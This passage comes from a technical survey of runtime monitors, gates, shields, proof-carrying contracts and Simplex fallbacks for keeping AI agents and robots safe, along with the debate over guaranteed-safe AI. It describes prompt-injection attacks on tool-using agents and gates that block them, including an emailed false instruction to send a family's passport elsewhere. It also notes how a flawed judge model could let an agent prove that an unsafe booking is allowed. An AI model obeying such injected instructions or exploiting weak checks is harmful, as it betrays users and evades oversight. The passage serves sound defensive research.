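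Suppose the probability of a violation must stay below 5%. The best gate always blocks both proposals if the first score is high. If that score is low, the gate permits the first proposal in about 35% of runs, and otherwise blocks it and permits the second. This blocks 0.55 harmless proposals per run on average. The best gate that uses only the current score and the time blocks 0.86, and one with a single fixed threshold blocks 1.14.

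Nobody has such a model for real agents, so Ray ran a 7-billion-parameter agent on AgentDojo with and without gates. The two gates used different judges and thresholds.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

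The smaller judge had done much worse at taking into account where an instruction came from, but its gate stopped far more attacks than the larger judge's gate because it blocked most calls. The larger judge's gate had an effect on attacks that could be due to chance. In one group of 560 office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the smaller judge's gate still reduced the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%.

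In a second round, Ray compared the same tasks with and without each gate. The stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five attacks succeeded only with it. The other gate prevented 29, but 22 succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that blocking can steer an agent into a different attack. But some of these cases may be ordinary variation, because the ungated runs produced 45 successful attacks the first time and 38 when repeated on the same tasks.

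### Proving the guard's code correct

Another approach is to prove parts of the system correct before the agent runs. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write a guard program from a safety request in ordinary language. The model also writes preconditions, which describe the inputs the program may receive, and postconditions, which describe what its answer must satisfy. After testing the program, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove that

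{preconditions} program {postconditions}

holds, meaning that every input that meets the preconditions leads to an answer that meets the postconditions. If the proof fails, the language model uses the error to revise the program or the conditions.

A suitable postcondition for the daily transfer limit is that any transfer the program permits keeps the day's total within the limit. The proof covers every possible amount, which testing could not do. At runtime, the guard only has to run the verified program before each action.

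The proof does not establish that the conditions express what the user wanted. The system can prompt the user to resolve ambiguities, but if nobody answers, it picks the most plausible interpretation. The proof also does not cover the program's inputs, which another language model extracts from the agent's data in Miculicich and colleagues' experiments. If that model extracts the amount of a $1,000 transfer as $100, the verified program may permit the transfer. For the rule about personal information, the guard still relies on a model to identify what the email contains.

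### A proof for every tool call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to prove that each tool call is safe. The people involved first write a formal contract with clauses that must hold at all times. The agent then runs inside a closed environment called the Airlock, which carries out a tool call only if the agent supplies a valid proof. Finding a proof may be hard, but the Airlock only has to check it, which it can do without trusting the agent.

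Each tool has a model, D(i, s, s′), that describes which states s′ can occur while the tool runs with input i from state s. To make a call, the agent must prove two things for every state s that satisfies the clauses and matches what the agent can see:

- The model allows at least one state s′.
- Every state s′ that the model allows satisfies the clauses.

The first condition rules out calls that the model does not cover, because the second condition would hold automatically for them. Like a shield that uses supports, the check ignores probabilities and requires the action to be safe in every possible state. The world may change while the agent looks for a proof, so the Airlock runs its own control step between calls, for example to end the contract before a deadline. The proof must still hold after an agreed number of these steps.

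In one example, a travel agency's agent books a three-night trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent opens an email containing a false instruction to send the passport elsewhere and tries to obey. The Airlock rejects the call because no valid proof exists that the recipient is the consulate. This check does not depend on where the instruction came from.

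Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold throughout the contract for every agent, including a malicious one, and have checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The proof checker and the Airlock's software work correctly, and the agent cannot act on anything the contract protects except through the Airlock.
- The tool models include everything that can happen during a call, including changes that the call does not cause.
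- The clauses express what the people involved want.

Some clauses also depend on a fallible judge. In the travel contract, a fixed language model rates hotels from photos and reviews, and its rating counts as correct. The Airlock records the first rating, so the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better one. But if the model gives a bad hotel an 8, the agent can prove that booking it satisfies the contract.

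Ray's theorem requires a gate that can decide, without outside help, whether each history is allowed. The Airlock can enforce clauses that no program can decide for every history, because the agent has to supply the proof. As a result, it also blocks safe calls whenever the agent cannot find a proof.

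## When a runtime check is the only tractable one

The Airlock checks a new proof for each tool call, so nobody has to prove in advance that everything the agent might do is safe. A monitor has a similar advantage because it assesses only the current run. Whether designers have to settle for a runtime check depends on the question they need to answer. The table compares five such questions about an agent in a POMDP.

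| Question | Cost | What the designers must know |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is this finite-state controller to fail? | Polynomial in the size of the model and the controller | The controller, and the model with its probabilities |
| Can some policy keep the risk below a given limit? | Undecidable, though an algorithm can approximate the lowest achievable risk; PSPACE-complete with a time limit | The model with its probabilities |
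| Does every policy keep the risk below a given limit? | Undecidable, and no algorithm can approximate the highest risk for every model | The model with its probabilities, but not the policy |
| Which actions keep the risk at zero (an absolute shield)? | Exponential in the number of states in the worst case | Which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities or the policy |
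| How risky is the current run? | Polynomial in the size of the model and the number of observations | The model, the risk of each state and the observations so far; the agent's choices can stay open |

Even a polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow for a monitor. In experiments by Junges and colleagues, updating the risk by unrolling the model took up to 0.14 seconds on average after 100 observations, excluding traces that had exceeded the one-second limit. The slowest update they report took 0.9 seconds, during which a robot moving at one meter per second would travel almost a meter.

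### Four conditions

Suppose a company uses a warehouse robot controlled by a neural network. Four features of the situation together rule out a general offline method for bounding the robot's risk:

- The policy is opaque or keeps changing. A supplier retrains the network every night.
- The run has no time limit. The robot works around the clock.
- The company tolerates some risk. It accepts a small chance of a collision.
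- The model belongs to no class with a suitable algorithm. Workers walk behind shelves, where the robot cannot see them.

If any of these conditions does not hold, an offline check becomes possible. For example, if the company replaces the network with a finite-state controller, a model checker can compute how often the controller fails. Hudák and colleagues took two to eight minutes to extract a controller from a trained network, so even nightly updates may leave enough time for extraction and verification. This option is lost only if the policy changes faster than the designers can verify it.

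When the task has a time limit, a program can search for the most dangerous policy, but this is practical only if the limit is short. A robot that has to cross one aisle in five steps, with four actions and five possible observations at each step, has 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible histories. With ten steps, it has about ten trillion.

If the company accepts no risk, it can compute an absolute shield that covers every nightly version of the network. But a worker could be behind almost any shelf in this warehouse, so the shield might never let the robot move.

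The model may also fall into a decidable class. Suppose the company keeps workers out, and the robot sees its own position but does not know which of several floor plans is correct. The floor plan never changes, so the model is posterior-deterministic once the designers assign a probability to each plan. The algorithm by Fijalkow and colleagues can then approximate the highest risk any policy could pose, although it may be too slow in practice.

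Even when all four conditions hold, designers should first try the bound that assumes the agent sees everything, because it can be computed in polynomial time. If the robot is so light and slow that it could hardly injure anyone even if programmed to, this bound may be low enough that no monitor is needed. A runtime check is the only tractable option when this bound is too high and other approximations also fail to settle whether the robot is safe enough.

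Replacing an offline proof with a runtime check does not remove the need for a model, and nobody has such a model for most tool-using language-model agents.

### Paying for a shield in advance

An absolute shield needs little computation while the agent runs, because the exponential computation happens before deployment. Designers first have to compute the winning region, which Sheng and colleagues could not do within an hour for the whole of one model with only 1,081 states.

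Computing a shield in advance is worthwhile if the designers can reuse it. A manufacturer could spend a week computing one and then install it in 10,000 identical robots. But if the warehouse shelves are rearranged every night, the designers need a new shield every night, even if the robot's policy stays the same.

Late observations can make the computation harder still. One method in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* ranks states by how long a delay they can tolerate, so that the shield can steer toward states that tolerate longer delays. With n states and a maximum delay of d steps, the computation this method needs in the worst case grows in proportion to nᵈ. For 100 states, raising the maximum delay from one step to three increases nᵈ from 100 to a million.

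### Looking a few steps ahead

Designers can also do most of the computation during the run and consider only what could happen soon. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests this in a two-player Snake game, where each player steers a snake through corridors to collect apples. The snake can change direction only at crossings, so the program uses the time between crossings to prepare for the next decision.

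The program builds a small model of what could happen within a chosen number of steps after the next crossing. For each corridor the snake could enter, it computes the probability of a collision within those steps, assuming the snake then acts as safely as possible. It blocks corridors that are too risky but always leaves the safest one open.

Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second in every test. Looking 20 steps ahead took about three seconds in the worst case, and looking almost 30 steps ahead could take minutes, because the time grows exponentially with the number of steps. An offline shield for a similar game on a map of comparable size had taken about six hours to compute, although it looked only ten steps ahead. The runtime method saves this time by ignoring situations that never occur. With the shield, a learning agent won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent that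 trained and played without one.

The guarantee covers only the chosen number of steps, so the snake may still enter an area where it will be trapped soon afterward. The program also has access to the whole board. If part of the state were hidden, the program would have to start from a belief about the state and allow for every observation the agent might receive, so it could look fewer steps ahead in the same time.

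### A verified fallback

A short lookahead is much safer if the agent always has a safe way out at the end of it. The Simplex architecture uses this idea, and engineers first developed it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. It combines an advanced controller that nobody has to trust, a simpler baseline controller that designers have proved safe, and a monitor that switches between them.

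The baseline controller is safe only if it takes over early enough. Its recoverable region is the set of states from which it can always avoid harm. Before each action by the advanced controller, the monitor checks whether the next state would still be in this region. If not, the baseline controller takes over immediately. The system therefore never leaves the recoverable region, whatever the advanced controller does.

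This guarantee has no time limit and covers a policy that is opaque or changes at every step. The designers only need to verify the baseline controller and the switching rule, instead of bounding the risk of every possible policy. Offline verification can therefore still be useful when the policy they want to deploy cannot be verified.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Neural Simplex Architecture* on a simulated rover crossing a field of obstacles. The baseline controller brakes, turns to a safe direction and drives on slowly enough to be able to stop. The rover's stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its maximum deceleration. With a top speed of 0.8 meters per second and a deceleration of 1.6 meters per second squared, that is 0.2 meters. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 meters and 0.01 meters for gaps between the sensors gives 0.41 meters, so at top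 speed the monitor must switch to the baseline controller if the next action would bring the rover closer than that to an obstacle.

In the original Simplex design, the baseline controller stayed in charge once it had taken over. In the neural version, the monitor returns control to the neural network when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 meters away, which leaves enough room to prevent another switch for several steps. In the meantime, the system retrains the network, with a large penalty for actions that would have led out of the recoverable region.

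The baseline controller had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs. It stayed in control for an average of 156 steps, or about 16 seconds, in those runs. Phan and colleagues then compared the original and retrained networks on the same 1,000 starting positions. The retrained network proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs, down from 100, and reached the target in 970, up from 865.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system on real hardware. In one experiment, a neural network had to balance a rod at the end of a rotating arm. The monitor calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of the rod and the arm. An index below 1 meant the safe controller could still bring the rod back to balance. The safe controller took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell below 0.1.

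The monitor ran every two milliseconds, and computing the index took less than half a microsecond. Sending the network the state and receiving its answer took much longer, up to 3.98 milliseconds, just within the four milliseconds between control actions. The monitor could also switch controllers if an answer came late. Nesti and colleagues ran the network and the monitor in separate virtual machines to protect the monitor from attacks on the network's software.

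Their monitor checked only the current state, although they acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next one. Without that prediction, a single bad action could move the rod from a recoverable state to one where the safe controller cannot save it. They left out the prediction because time and computing resources were limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. Their experiments never produced this kind of failure, but do not rule it out.

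Hidden states make it harder to decide when to switch controllers. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers see the full state, and warn that reconstructing it from past observations is prone to error. If the rover's distance sensor can be wrong by 0.1 meters, the 0.41-meter limit has to rise to 0.51 meters. More generally, the monitor can require every state with nonzero probability under the current belief to be recoverable, or limit the baseline controller's average risk under that belief.

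### When monitoring is not enough

A monitor cannot prevent harm if nothing unusual happens beforehand. Suppose one package in 1,000 contains a faulty battery that catches fire when the warehouse robot lifts it, with no earlier heat or smell. Each lift has a 0.1% risk of fire, so a monitor with a 1% threshold never raises an alarm, and one with a threshold below 0.1% stops every lift. The company needs to change the system itself, for example by testing batteries before they arrive or having the robot work inside a fireproof enclosure.

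A timely alarm may also be useless without a good fallback. Phan and colleagues tested their system on a simulated artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a patient with diabetes. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and the baseline controller can only turn off the pump, not remove insulin already delivered. The monitor therefore has to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it, by simulating whether the patient's blood sugar would stay in the safe range if the pump stopped afterward.

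Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The baseline controller took over in 250 of the first 400 runs but in none of the remaining 9,600. This worked because the monitor had access to the simulated patient's exact state. If a real patient skipped a meal and the monitor didn't detect it, the monitor could allow a dose after which turning off the pump would no longer keep the patient safe.

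Waiting for more evidence does not help if the observations never distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. In the two-door example with uninformative sounds, the monitor must either let the agent open a door at a 50% risk or stop it every time. The polynomial-time check that Grigore and Kiefer describe can sometimes detect this problem before deployment. If it does, the designers need a better sensor, a less dangerous set of actions, or a proof that the agent avoids the ambiguous situation.

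### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

The choice between proofs and runtime checks is part of a wider dispute about how to make advanced AI safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) propose giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees based on three components. A world model describes how the system's actions could affect its environment, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, but it does not otherwise have to be complete.

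Critics doubt that designers can build such models. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive proofs about the real world. Dickson adds that even with such rules, accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard to get. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that one kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety, partly because AI systems limited to such tools would be uncompetitive.

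Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can support a guarantee without being exact. For example, if a model gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, a proof can rely on that limit. Formal verification researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation. It may allow things that never happen, but it must not exclude anything that can.

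Whether this is useful depends on how much the model allows. The driving shield tested in CARLA assumed a cautious limit on how far a pedestrian could move, and the car could still drive. To prove that an AI system cannot manipulate people, designers would need a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and a commenter on Ammann's article asks how anyone could produce one. There is no obvious limit, comparable to a maximum walking speed, on how much a conversation can change someone's behavior. A model that allowed for every possible reaction would be sound, but a verifier using it could block almost every conversation.

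Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, argues in a comment on the same article that many guarantees need only a much simpler model. He proposes putting a "gatekeeper" between an AI system and a dangerous machine. The AI system must prove that its request meets a specification, and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof. For a machine that makes DNA, the gatekeeper would only check whether a sequence is on a list approved by a biosafety board, so it would not need to work out which sequences are harmful to humans. This largely answers the objection about microbiology for that machine, but it leaves the difficult biological judgments to the board and blocks useful new sequences until the board approves them.

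The two sides also disagree about how strong the promised guarantees are. Martinez Suñe denies that the approach promises a 0% failure rate, and points out that a specification can allow some probability of harm. This makes the goal more realistic, but the probabilities in the world model then have to be reliable too.

The talk *Provably Safe AI* proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. The comparison supports requiring evidence about risk, but it does not show that the evidence must be a formal proof, since regulators approve drugs based largely on clinical trials. The talk also describes a program that extracts an algorithm from a neural network as ordinary code, which a verifier then proves correct. The example is a network that adds numbers. Addition has an exact specification, which most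 tasks in the physical world lack.

Ammann suggests checking at runtime whether observations match the world model and switching to a trusted backup system if they don't. One critic, who had been offered co-authorship of the 2024 paper, supports monitoring but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The critic overlooks that the guarantee depends on the model. A proof can be correct while the model omits something important, and a monitor can sometimes detect the omission before it causes harm. But the critic is right that such a guarantee is weaker than the word implies.

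The same critic called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a working demonstration. Another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA, a British government research agency, was funding projects to test the approach. The Airlock that Ciliberto and colleagues built in 2026 resembles Omohundro's gatekeeper, since it lets an agent act only with a valid proof. It shows that the approach can work for tool calls with precise contracts. The dispute about open-ended settings remains, because the Airlock's guarantee requires tool models that include everything that can happen during a call. Ray also counts several existing guardrails for language-model agents as examples of the guaranteed-safe approach, but notes that their developers report violation rates measured in experiments.

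Better AI could make some of this work easier. In a reply to Dickson, Omohundro agrees with most of the specific criticisms but expects AI systems to become much better at mathematics, and warns that they will also become more powerful adversaries. AI systems have since improved greatly at mathematics. This makes proofs easier to find, but a proof based on a wrong model is just as unreliable when an AI system finds it.

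Some researchers hope to learn the world models as well. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a program can verify. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error such a simplification introduces. Yu's *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety, because errors in an agent's observations, memory, planning or later updates can also lead to unsafe decisions.
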